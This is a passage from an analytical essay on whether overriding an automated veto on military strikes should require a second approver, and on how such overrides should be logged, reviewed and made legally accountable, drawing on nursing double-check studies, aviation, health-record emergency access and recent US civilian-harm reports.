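If the critics are even partly right, the most important person in the launcher case may be whoever set the check to block a strike when the chance of people in the building is above 20 per cent. That choice will affect hundreds of cases, while the override holder decides one at a time. A force should therefore settle who sets the limit as carefully as who may lift the veto. The simplest arrangement is to give both jobs to the same echelon, so that a division that keeps having to override the limit can change it.

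## Should an override need a second person's approval?

While a machine veto is in force, a missile launches only if an officer approves the strike and the automated check finds nothing against it. If the officer can lift the veto alone, the strike needs only his approval. Requiring separate approval from another authorised person restores a second check.

An officer who overrides vetoes alone is choosing from a much worse set of strikes than commanders faced before machine vetoes, because the check blocks a larger share of forbidden strikes than of lawful ones. Suppose that 2 of every 100 approved strikes are forbidden, and that the check blocks 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the lawful ones. It then blocks about 1.8 forbidden strikes and 4.9 lawful ones, so 27 per cent of the blocked strikes are forbidden. This weakens the objection that a second approval is unnecessary because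 one-person overrides only restore the old arrangement, in which commanders approved strikes alone.

Counting keys is a poor guide, though, if the second person always agrees.

### A rule against accidental firing

Arkin's two-person override comes from a safety rule in the US Department of Defense's 2007 *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*. Firing a weapon requires at least "two independent and unique validated messages in the proper sequence", each from a separate action. The two messages shouldn't both come from the vehicle that carries the weapon. The rule is meant to prevent unintended arming or firing. A software fault or a slip of the hand might produce one message, but it is unlikely to produce two different ones in the right order.

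The 2007 rule doesn't require two people. The messages come from an "authorized entity", which can be a person or a machine. In one of the guide's examples, a drone's satellite-navigation receiver prevents arming until the drone is inside a chosen area, and the command to fire comes from elsewhere. The receiver controls one of the conditions for firing, much as a machine with a veto does. Arkin and colleagues reworded the rule to require two different people.

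The US Department of Defense's updated guide, *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), keeps the two messages only as a detail under a broader rule against unintended firing, and a single operator can send both by taking two separate actions. Current American guidance therefore gives little support to a two-person override.

Another part of the 2021 guide comes closer to a real second opinion, because it requires whoever controls the weapon to get permission from a command authority before firing. In the guide's example, the controller mistakenly asks to fire on friendly troops, and the commander recognises them and refuses. The two-message rule can't catch an honest mistake like this, because a mistaken operator will send both messages deliberately.

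### What the second officer does in a nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of two people having to act together. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Military staff confirm that the order comes from the president and send a coded message to the launch crews. In an underground control centre for land-based missiles, two officers each compare the message with codes from a locked safe. Both must then turn their keys at about the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to turn both. Usually a crew in another control centre has to do the same.

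These officers check that the order is genuine and are not asked to judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for the job, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Officers have a duty to refuse a plainly illegal order, but a coded message gives them little information for judging whether an order is legal.

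Requiring a second person to confirm the order, as in a nuclear launch, would protect the people in the clinic from a forged order or a rogue officer. It would not protect them from an honest officer who wrongly believes the patients have left, which is probably the more common danger. To catch that mistake, the second person would need to examine the evidence and be free to refuse.

### When two approvers make the same mistake

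Suppose each of two approvers wrongly accepts a bad override with probability p. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept it with probability p². If their mistakes are related, the probability is higher:

P(both accept) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if one person's mistake makes the other's no more likely, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. The extra term is the amount by which the chance that both are wrong exceeds p². It equals ρ times p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p.

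If each of two approvers accepts a bad override 20 per cent of the time, both accept it 4 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, 12 per cent when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 20 per cent when it is 1, which is no better than having one approver.

A second approver will also turn down some good overrides. If each person accepts a good one 80 per cent of the time, two independent people both accept it 64 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for 100 vetoes, 20 of them correct, again assuming that a forbidden strike is ten times as bad as a lost lawful one. Net benefit is measured in lawful strikes, compared with allowing no overrides.

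| Who must approve | Bad overrides that go ahead | Good overrides that go ahead | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 80% | +24 |
| Two people, ρ = 1 | 20% | 80% | +24 |
| Two people, ρ = 0.5 | 12% | 72% | +34 |
| Two people, ρ = 0 | 4% | 64% | +43 |
| Two people, ρ = 0.5, half the answers too late | 6% | 36% | +17 |
| Two people, ρ = 0, half the answers too late | 2% | 32% | +22 |

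On these invented figures, a second approver is well worth having if the answer comes in time. If half the answers come after the launcher has gone, even a perfectly independent second approver does slightly worse than one person deciding alone. A second approver also makes things worse if fewer than about one in eleven of the machine's vetoes is correct, because the force then loses more from refusing good overrides than it gains from stopping bad ones.

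Several things in a strike cell can lead both people to make the same mistake, which pushes ρ towards 1. Both may read the same database entry, which wrongly lists the building as empty. Both may watch the same drone feed, which doesn't show the back door. The second person may be a captain whose colonel has already said yes. Or the first officer may invite agreement by asking, "It's empty, agreed?"

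Under the 2007 guide, a vehicle may not treat the command to arm as permission to fire, because the second step would then depend on the first. An officer who approves an override because a colleague has approved it creates much the same dependence.

### Two nurses checking one dose

Hospitals seem to have studied second checks more closely than armed forces have. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them, and each nurse should check the drug and dose independently.

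Johanna Westbrook's team at Macquarie University watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital and compared their observations with the patients' records. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports that hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses checked together nearly every time, but only 36 of the checks (1 per cent) were independent. In 92.5 per cent of cases, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the answer. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower when a double check was required, but the plausible range ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher, so the result is consistent with a modest benefit or a slight harm.

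The result was better where the second check was optional. Nurses asked for one in 416 of 1,577 such cases, and the odds of an error were 0.71 times as high when they did as when they didn't. Perhaps nurses can tell which doses need another look. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so the nurses who asked may have been more careful or less rushed. The result therefore doesn't show that the officer who wants the launcher destroyed should decide whether he needs a second opinion.

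The team later ran a randomised simulation with 82 nurses, planting errors in the medicines and requiring the paired nurses to check independently. Nurses working alone found 66 per cent of the errors and pairs found 78 per cent. A lone nurse therefore missed about 34 per cent, and if two nurses' mistakes were unrelated, both would have missed about 11 per cent. The pairs missed 22 per cent, which implies a ρ of about 0.5, even though the procedure was meant to keep the nurses independent.

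Among nurses with at least five years' experience, detection rose from 63 per cent alone to 83 per cent in pairs, which implies a ρ below 0.2. Among newer nurses it fell from 73 per cent to 67, though that could be due to chance. In the formula a pair can't do worse than one person, so if the fall was real, p itself must have gone up because each nurse looked less carefully when someone else was going to look too, which psychologists call social loafing.

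In a strike cell, an officer who would otherwise study a clinic's roof for a minute might glance at it for ten seconds because the division will also check it. Requiring a second approval can therefore make the first review less careful, and a force that simply adds signatures may not notice.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should end mandatory double checks. She cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that stopped requiring them for high-risk medicines and recorded no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 children. That is fairly strong evidence about hospitals, though a before-and-after comparison in one unit could miss a small rise in rare errors. It applies poorly to overrides, because a hospital that drops the second nurse still has barcode scanners and electronic records to catch mistakes,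 whereas a force that lifts a veto has just set its automated check aside. Westbrook also emphasizes that nurses make less individual effort when they check in pairs. This reduced their individual detections by about a tenth, although the pairs in the trial still found more errors overall.

Other research is similarly mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies and rated three as good. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks. None of the 13 examined harm to patients. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that, in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, double checks caught more errors than single checks but still missed many.

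Emergencies are the closest hospital equivalent to a strike on a launcher that is about to leave. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the two nurses went over the step that was wrong and didn't notice. Two officers could read "clinic, unoccupied" aloud to each other and miss an error in the same way.

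### Juniors who don't challenge seniors

Airline cockpits are a better guide than nursing to what happens when the second approver is a junior officer, because a captain outranks the first officer, while two nurses are often of similar rank.

In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board published a review of 37 major accidents from 1978 to 1990 to which the actions of American airline crews had contributed. In 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge a mistake. The captain was flying in about four-fifths of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. So these accidents were more common on flights where the junior pilot had to correct the senior one. The review can't show how often juniors stay silent, because it left out flights where a first officer prevented an accident by speaking up. Airlines now train first officers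 to object and captains to invite objections.

Junior nurses may similarly hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation, as *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes.

Arkin prefers that the two people be the operator and the operator's immediate superior. Their difference in rank does no harm if the operator asks for the override and the superior decides, because the superior can refuse without fear. But if the superior wants the strike and the operator has to confirm it, the operator may be afraid to refuse, which makes the second approval nearly worthless. A force that uses this pair should make sure that the request always comes from the operator, or at least that the operator answers before hearing what the superior thinks.

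### Choosing the second approver

| Second approver | What pulls the answer towards the officer's | What helps the approver disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate superior | The same mission and the same briefings | Higher rank |
| Legal adviser in the strike cell | The same screens, and hearing the whole discussion | Different training and, in some forces, a separate reporting line |
| Officer outside the chain of command | Reliance on the brigade for facts | Little stake in the launcher |
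| Officer from a remote duty pool | The same databases | No acquaintance with the officer, and access to other sources if the force provides them |

A lawyer suits the role of second approver, because a lawyer is better placed to refuse an override than to grant one. But a lawyer who has sat in the cell all day listening to the hunt for the launcher isn't very independent.

The remote pool would be a new institution, staffed around the clock by trained officers who answer override requests from many brigades. The system should assign an officer at random, so that nobody can choose a sympathetic one. Pool officers would see far more requests than anyone in a single brigade, and could learn to recognize bad ones. Like any outside officer, they would need their own satellite or drone imagery, and they would be out of reach whenever the enemy jams the link.

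The second approver could be another machine, as in the 2007 guide's navigation example. A machine that uses different sensors and data from the machine that issued the veto might have a lower ρ than a colleague at the next desk. But another machine won't help if the override is based on a phone call from the clinic's director.

### Answering blind or in turn

In a blind procedure, both approvers get the evidence at the same time and each enters an answer before seeing the other's. When approvers answer in turn, the officer explains why he thinks the clinic is empty, and the second person then agrees or refuses. Most of the nurses in the observational study used this second procedure.

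A blind procedure should lower ρ, and it can also be quicker. If the officer needs three minutes to decide and the second approver needs four, asking them at the same time takes four minutes, while asking them in turn takes seven of the twelve available. But the officer may know something that isn't in the file, and somebody has to pass it on to the second approver.

A mixed procedure could keep most of both advantages. The officer would record the new fact and its source, such as "director phoned at 14:10", but leave out his conclusion. The second approver would then answer a question that needs more than a yes or no, such as how many people are probably in the building. If that answer differs widely from the officer's, the veto would stand until one of them has better information.

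A force could measure ρ, the correlation between the two approvers' errors, by slipping override requests it knows are bad into exercises. If each approver accepts 20 out of 100, and both accept the same 12, ρ is 0.5. People on an exercise know that the clinic isn't real, so ρ might be different in real operations, but even a rough estimate would help a force choose between a lawyer in the cell and an officer in a remote pool as the second approver.

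### What a second key costs

In the observational study, a double check took 6.4 minutes on average, more than half the time the officer has. Part of the delay in a hospital comes from finding a second nurse, so a force can save time by keeping the approver at a desk with the picture on the screen. This is expensive because staffing one desk day and night takes about five people, and one desk may not be enough if two requests arrive at once.

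A second check can bring little benefit for the time it takes. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, but the original researchers doubted that the difference was clinically relevant. Westbrook's team found that double-checking 1,000 doses takes about 107 hours. If both figures held in one hospital, avoiding each error would take roughly 125 hours of checking. Most medication errors do little harm, whereas a mistaken strike could kill a clinic's patients, and a force would willingly spend 125 hours to prevent that. The usual constraint on checking a strike is the number of minutes available.

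People also skip second checks or do them without really checking. The systematic review found that nurses did between 52 and 97 per cent of the required double checks, and Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons. Software can require a second code to lift a veto, but it can't stop a tired approver from reading his code out to the officer.

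Each approver may also feel less responsible, because he can assume that the other has looked properly. One remedy is to make the officer responsible for judging whether the clinic is empty and the second approver for judging whether the strike is worth the risk. Each then knows what he is answerable for, which matters for any later inquiry. But only one person would be checking whether the clinic is empty, and the force wanted a second approver to guard against a mistake about that.

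### Keeping the second key for the gravest vetoes

The usual response to these drawbacks is to require a second person's approval only where a mistake would be worst. Zhao and colleagues recommend the same for hospitals. Approvers would probably also pay more attention to each request if they received fewer. The force would have to define the gravest cases in advance, by the number of deaths the check predicts in the worst case, and the officer seeking the override shouldn't be able to move a request out of that category.

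If the predicted harm is high enough to send the decision from the brigade to the division, an override already needs two people, because an officer at the brigade asks for it and someone at the division has to agree. Adding a third person would mostly add delay. An override that stays within the brigade should at least need the agreement of another officer at the same headquarters. That officer's ρ is probably high, so for the vetoes with the worst possible outcomes, the force should get the second approval from outside the headquarters, using the remote pool if it has one.

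The exception for troops under attack should also waive the second person's approval, since a platoon may not have four minutes to wait for it. A strike on the launcher beside the clinic doesn't qualify just because the launcher's next missile might hit someone. If it did, nearly every strike on a weapon would count as self-defence.

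## What should be recorded, who should review it, and who is answerable?

Whether it takes one officer or two to override a veto, someone will later have to judge whether the decision was right. By then the launcher will be gone, the drone will be elsewhere, and knowing the outcome will have changed how the officers remember the decision. Reviewers can rely only on what the force recorded at the time, which may be very little.

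In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer at US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, said that month that machine-learning software had helped to identify them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near a parked car, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When reporters asked whether AI was the source of the error, a Central Command spokesperson said there was no indication of AI anywhere in the targeting process, then added, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

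Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, took this to mean that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on AI. The quoted words cover one strike and one official's list, so they don't prove such a broad claim. They do show that Central Command could not connect a death it had investigated to the software that may have picked the target. Airwars says the hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments it has read have not so far examined the technology behind the choice of target.

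Recording whether AI generated the intelligence behind a strike doesn't seem technically difficult. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, uses AI so routinely that it puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. Somebody would have to copy that label into the strike record.

### What the record should contain

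The table shows what a useful record might hold for the launcher case, with invented entries.

| Item | Entry | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The veto and its reason | 14:06, blocked: clinic inside the blast area, 70 per cent chance of people inside, limit 20 per cent | Which rule blocked the strike |
| Data and software | Clinic's register entry 11 weeks old, satellite image from 06:40, version numbers of the model and the blast tables | Whether old data or a faulty model caused the veto |
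| What the officer saw | A copy of the screen, and drone footage from 13:56 | Whether he had grounds for his belief |
| What changed after the veto | 14:08, aim point moved, check run again, still blocked | Whether anyone tried another plan or edited the data |
| The reason for the override | Clinic's director phoned the liaison officer at 14:10 to say that everyone had left | Which fact the officer disputed, and on whose word |
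| Who approved, and when | Officer at brigade 14:12, second approver 14:14, each answer stored separately | Whether both had the authority and whether one copied the other |
| The outcome | Launcher destroyed 14:16, clinic damaged, casualties unknown until somebody visits | Whether the veto was mistaken |

The data entry matters because old data is a common source of error, as it probably was in the strike on the Iranian school. Lawmakers have asked whether the military used AI and whether a human verified the target (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). A record with the date of the data and the name of the last person to check it would answer both questions quickly.

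A number records the degree of certainty better than a word does. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff had not standardised how certain the intelligence must be before a commander can treat a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that nobody had asked it to. Without a standard, "probable" may mean 60 per cent in one brigade and 85 per cent in another, and a reviewer who compares the two will draw the wrong conclusion.

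The outcome of the strike is the hardest entry to fill in, and the people who fired shouldn't record it. The entry should also allow "unknown". In May the top US commander for the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). If reviewers count a blank as "no harm", every override in a place nobody can visit will look correct.

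The software should also keep a record when officers leave a veto in place. Otherwise analysts can count the overrides that were right but not the mistaken vetoes that nobody challenged. It should also record refused override requests, checks that somebody has switched off, and changes to the data, such as an analyst marking a clinic "empty" two minutes before the strike passes the software's checks.

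### Keeping the record honest

Officers with only twelve minutes shouldn't spend them on paperwork, and a record written the next morning will reflect what people have learned since. The software should therefore record nearly everything automatically, leaving officers to add only what it can't capture, which is the fact they dispute and how they know it. In 2021 the inspector general's office found that Central Command had followed its procedures for strikes but had kept inconsistent records of civilian casualties. Without complete records, the command could not show that its subordinates had followed policy or draw proper lessons.

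The record should be hard to alter. A standard method is to give each entry a short fingerprint, calculated from its own contents and from the fingerprint of the entry before it:

fingerprintₙ = H(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

H is a hash function, a calculation whose result changes completely if a single character of the input changes. If somebody later changes the time of the director's call from 14:20 to 14:10, so that it seems to come before the override, the fingerprints of that entry and every later entry no longer match. Corrections are added as new entries beside the old ones.

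A brigade with sole control of the log could change an entry and recalculate the whole chain, so it must send each fingerprint to an office outside the brigade. This is enough to expose tampering. A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes long, so the brigade can send it over a radio link too weak for video and send the full record when the link improves. If the brigade numbers its entries, a missing number reveals a deletion. These measures can't detect a lie the officer tells when he first types the reason.

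The outside copy should go to an inspector or a legal office that doesn't answer to the commander running the operation. The company that built the check is a poor choice because it benefits when the check's vetoes look correct. Whoever holds the copy has to guard it closely, because an enemy who stole it would learn which signs make the check block a strike.

### What hospitals learned from emergency access

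Hospitals have logged overrides for many years. Their computer systems limit which staff may open a patient's record, but usually let a clinician "break the glass" and open it anyway in an emergency. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual conditions as a mandatory justification, an automatic log entry and a review afterwards. Armed forces would probably settle on much the same rule.

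The Norwegian experience is discouraging. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on such exceptions. So many staff used them, and so often, that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. They also concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible, partly because it was huge and partly because staff had chosen ready-made reasons or typed uninformative ones. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites figures from a Norwegian study, perhaps the same one, in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patients' records by authorising themselves, and about 45 per cent of the system's users had done so.

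Rostad and Edsberg still found the informative reasons useful as starting points for new rules that would let staff do the same work without an exception. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, a later study from Buenos Aires by Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, describes how a hospital based its access rules on a qualitative study and then classified the accesses in its logs. A force could do the same with vetoes. If thirty officers in a month write that a clinic has moved, the force should correct the register and probably shouldn't reprimand the officers.

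Australia's national health record has a similar feature. Patients can control access to their information, but others can override those controls in an emergency, according to the Australian National Audit Office. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *My Health Record Emergency Access Summary Assessment Report* sets out the legal test, which is broadly that the provider must reasonably believe access is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to somebody. PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk* quotes the audit office's finding that monthly uses of the override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and that only 8.2 per cent of uses were as intended.

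Some of the rise may be innocent, because the system switched from opt-in to opt-out over the same months and so held many more records. That wouldn't explain why over nine-tenths of the uses were for something else. The agency in charge also wasn't checking emergency access properly. It did not have "sufficient assurance arrangements" for it, according to the audit passage in GovTech Review's *My Health Record expansion "largely effective"*.

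Strike overrides should be far rarer than openings of a medical file, so the log should stay short enough for people to read. Uninformative reasons will be a problem here too. If a menu offers "military necessity" and "visual confirmation", officers will choose those every time. The form should ask for the disputed fact, the source and the time of the observation, and reviewers should send vague entries back from the first week, before officers learn that such entries are accepted.

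### Who hears at once

Some medical trials tell different people about an override at different times. In *The ProPrems trial*, an Australian study of probiotics for very premature babies, staff were not supposed to know which babies were getting the probiotic. In a true emergency, one of the five chief investigators could break the code after consulting at least one other. The investigator had to document the reason and tell the project leader immediately. A report on the events that led to the emergency then went to the ethics committees and the national regulator.

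For a strike, the software should immediately notify the duty officer at the next echelon and a legal office that isn't advising the brigade. Arkin's design also notifies counsel, though for every override. It seems better to reserve the instant notice for the events that somebody senior might need to act on:

- an override of a veto that protects a medical site, an ambulance or people who may be surrendering
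- an override where the worst predicted outcome exceeds the brigade's own limit for civilian deaths
- an override without the normal second approval, including one in self-defence or during a loss of communications
- a change to the data behind a veto, after which the same strike passes
- new information that contradicts the reason for the override
- a crew member's refusal to fire
- a gap in the log.

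If division received an alert for every veto, the duty officer would soon stop reading them. When the brigade overrides a veto, it notifies division but doesn't need permission or wait for an answer. If the notice arrives before the missile lands, a senior officer who knows something the brigade doesn't may be able to call off the strike.

### From legal review to a better check

A lawyer who took no part in the decision should review the override within a few days, perhaps three. That leaves time to collect imagery and interview the people involved before their memories fade or their unit moves. The lawyer has to answer two questions: whether the officer decided reasonably on what he knew, and whether the veto was mistaken. An officer who relied on the director's call may have decided reasonably even if the director was lying. An officer who guessed correctly that the clinic was empty was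 only lucky. If the force looks only at the outcome, it will punish the first officer and fail to notice that the second was guessing.

If the lawyer finds signs of a crime, the file should go to criminal investigators. If not, the review should continue even after it finds the strike lawful. U.S. Central Command investigated a 2023 strike in Syria that killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, whom US forces had mistaken for an Al Qaeda target. It concluded that the strike complied with the law of armed conflict but that the process needed several improvements. It classified many of the facts and other findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvements were the right ones or whether anyone made them.

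Every month or so, analysts should compare override rates by unit and by type of veto. Comparing units alone can mislead, because they may receive different mixes of vetoes. Suppose two brigades both override 10 per cent of ambulance vetoes and 50 per cent of blast-area vetoes. In one month brigade A gets 10 ambulance vetoes and 40 blast-area vetoes, while brigade B gets 40 and 10. Brigade A overrides 21 of its 50 vetoes (42 per cent) and brigade B only 9 (18 per cent), although they behave identically. A very low rate isn't necessarily good either, since people may be editing the data instead of overriding, or accepting vetoes they know are wrong.

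The last stage is to fix the faults behind mistaken vetoes. Each correction needs an owner and a deadline. Changing the clinic's register entry might take an hour, while moving the limit from 20 to 30 per cent needs the commander who set it. Other units should hear about a fault as soon as somebody confirms it, because they are probably hitting the same one. When engineers retrain the check, they should count an override as evidence against it only if a reviewer has confirmed that the override was right. Officers will have lifted some correct vetoes, and a model that learned from those would stop blocking strikes that it ought to block.

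### Every override, or a sample?

Sampling takes little effort and works well for estimating a rate. Suppose reviewers investigate 100 overrides at random and find that 80 were right. The true share is then probably between 72 and 88 per cent. The whole range is below the 91 per cent required in the earlier example, so under that example's assumptions the sample would be enough to show that the rule is doing harm.

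Reviewing a random sample of overrides is a poor way to find particular cases. If a share q of overrides is seriously wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is about (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 5 per cent, a sample of 20 misses them all 36 per cent of the time, and a sample of 60 about 5 per cent of the time. Even a sample that catches one bad override usually leaves others unread. That is tolerable for hospital files but hard to defend to the family of somebody killed in the clinic, who will want to know about that strike rather than the overall rate.

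The force should review every override and a sample of its other decisions. A brigade with 40 vetoes in a week and 8 overrides would have lawyers read all 8, along with perhaps 8 of the 32 vetoes that officers left in place. They should also look at a few strikes that the check allowed, to see what it misses. An outside office should draw the sample after the event, so that nobody knows in advance which decisions it will include. This is manageable at eight overrides a week, but a backlog could build quickly if the pace of strikes rose.

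### Do the reviewers exist?

The United States has recently had the beginnings of a suitable system. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan on civilian harm with 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, cells in the major commands to assess reports of harm, and a project to build a shared database of incidents.

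The inspector general's report of May 2026 supports the press accounts of what happened next. None of the 11 objectives was complete by the deadline. As of September 2025, the plan's steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Army had stopped funding the database, and the Center had lost its leaders and much of its staff. One major command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. All this happened without any formal decision. In February 2025 two senior officials proposed cutting back the programme, and offices stopped work even though the secretary had not announced a ruling as of April 2026.

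Some of the problems began before the cuts, though press accounts give this less attention. The steering committee didn't name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024, and many offices struggled to hire qualified people. The database that the Army abandoned was unfinished, and user testing had found it unusable. The committee tracked progress through self-reports, which a Pentagon official described as incomplete and inaccurate, although the Joint Staff says it verified them.

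Two smaller findings matter most for an override log. Joint Staff guidance covered the first report of civilian harm but didn't specify which follow-up reports a command must file, by when, or to which office. It also set no minimum standard for the assessment cells, such as a list of questions to answer every time, and few commands had practised using their cells. An override review added to this system would be part of a process with no deadlines for follow-up reports and no standard questions.

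Policy officials refused to let the inspector general's staff watch a steering committee meeting and denied them access to the tracking tool. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, responded to the draft by saying that the department already complies with the law because it has named a responsible official and the Center still has full-time staff, and that he saw no need for a compliance plan. The inspector general's office disagreed and left its recommendations open.

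There are doubts about the watchdog as well. According to Just Security, the report took shape during an upheaval in which the administration dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, and his successor's past ties to the administration have raised concerns about independence. But Just Security also says that many of the findings match earlier research by CIVIC, a group that works on protecting civilians in war. The Center's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept that the report was a "whitewash", so at least one critic thinks it was too mild. The Intercept also reports that ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in July that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply with the law, and notes that he had fired the military's top lawyers. Those firings matter because the three-day review is of little use if the lawyer fears for his job.

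The DoD Office of Inspector General is still reviewing targeting, and in May it announced an evaluation of how US Southern Command chooses and approves targets.

Even at full strength, these bodies would have missed many bad overrides, because they mostly respond to reports of harm. If the officer fires on a guess and the clinic is empty, nobody reports anything. An override review has to start from the decision to override, and a log makes that possible.

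After a grave mistake, reviewers may also need the power to order a pause. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after serious civilian harm. Suspending a brigade's power to override one type of veto until the lawyer reports would be a much smaller demand than pausing a whole campaign in the middle of a war, and the brigade could still strike anything the check allows.

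### What the officer knew

Current law, as Lyngaas puts it, makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences but sets no explicit limits on AI in the process. A veto doesn't move any of that responsibility to the machine, but it does change the evidence about what the officer knew.

Courts judge an attack on the information available to the attacker at the time. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target and to take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. The United States hasn't joined the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. After a logged veto, the officer can't say he didn't know about the clinic. He can still say he believed it was empty, and the only evidence against this in the log is a 70 per cent estimate.

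Whether that makes him a criminal depends on the court. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers an attacker who knows that the attack will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. If the officer had a real reason to doubt an estimate of such harm, the estimate probably doesn't amount to that knowledge. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough in cases of attacks on civilians. The same log entry would be more dangerous to him before a court like that, especially if he gave only a one-word reason. An honest mistake about the facts is normally not a war crime, so the entry about the director's call, with its time and source, may be his best protection.

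Most cases never reach such a court. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The US military's investigation found that the crew had sent the target's coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing, and that nobody there noticed they matched a hospital on the no-strike list. It concluded that the strike wasn't a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced criminal charges. An automated check would probably have caught the match. If somebody had then overridden the check, the investigators couldn't have blamed the strike on a failure to read the list.

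Grimal and Pollard go further. They expect the duty of precaution to require future commanders to use AI that can question their orders, and to "respect" its refusals. If that were the law, almost every override would look like a breach. This seems too strong, because the duty is to use all reasonably available information, and sometimes the best information comes from a phone call rather than the AI. The weaker claim is convincing. A commander who has such a check and switches it off without a reason will find it hard to argue that he took every feasible precaution.

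### Superiors and crews

Under Additional Protocol I and the statute of the International Criminal Court, superiors can be held criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if, roughly, they knew or should have known that the subordinates were committing those crimes or about to, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Instant notices make it much harder for a superior to plead ignorance. In the Čelebići case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that the information only has to be available to the superior, who need not have read it. A division commander with forty unopened notices about one captain would have a weak defence if the captain turned out to be firing on clinics deliberately.

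The rule applies only if the subordinates' acts are crimes, so a run of honest mistakes doesn't make the division commander a war criminal. It may still show that he is a bad commander, and his superiors can remove him for that. For the notices to have this effect, they must go to a named post with the power to act, because no one in particular has a duty to act on notices sent to a shared mailbox.

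The soldiers who launch the missile must themselves refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality would be obvious to any ordinary person. Countries differ on when soldiers may disobey. Grimal and Pollard describe the American rule as allowing a soldier to disobey only if the act is clearly unlawful, whereas German practice requires orders to be compatible with human dignity and to serve an official purpose.

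An override doesn't by itself make an order manifestly unlawful, since the machine may well be wrong and two officers have said so. But if the launch crew can see on their own camera a nurse wheeling a patient through the clinic door, they should hold fire whatever the officers have approved. The crew's screen ought to show that a veto was overridden and why, because a reason such as "director says everyone has left" helps them know what to look for. If they refuse, the instant notice makes it harder for the officer to quietly find a more obedient crew.

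The log should also identify the post that set the 20 per cent limit and the post responsible for keeping the clinic's entry up to date. The people in those posts are unlikely to face criminal charges for a mistake, but if an inquiry can see only who operated the system, it will blame the operators for faults that began months earlier.

### Will officers defer to a mistaken veto?

The main objection to this recording is that it will frighten officers into obeying vetoes they know are wrong. An officer who overrides a veto has his name sent to a lawyer, but if he obeys it and lets a launcher go, and its next missile kills a family, hardly anyone will trace their deaths to his decision.

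Adding one term to the earlier arithmetic for hard and soft vetoes can show how strong this effect might be. A is still the harm of a forbidden strike and B the loss from blocking a lawful one. Let k be the trouble that a review will cause the officer personally, in the same units, and p his estimate of the chance that the veto is mistaken. He will then override only when:

p > (A + k) / (A + B)

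With A at 10 and B at 1, the threshold was 91 per cent without a review. If k is 0.5, it rises to about 95 per cent. If k is 1, meaning that he minds the review as much as losing the launcher, the threshold is 100 per cent and he never overrides. The soft veto then works as a hard one, although nobody decided that it should.

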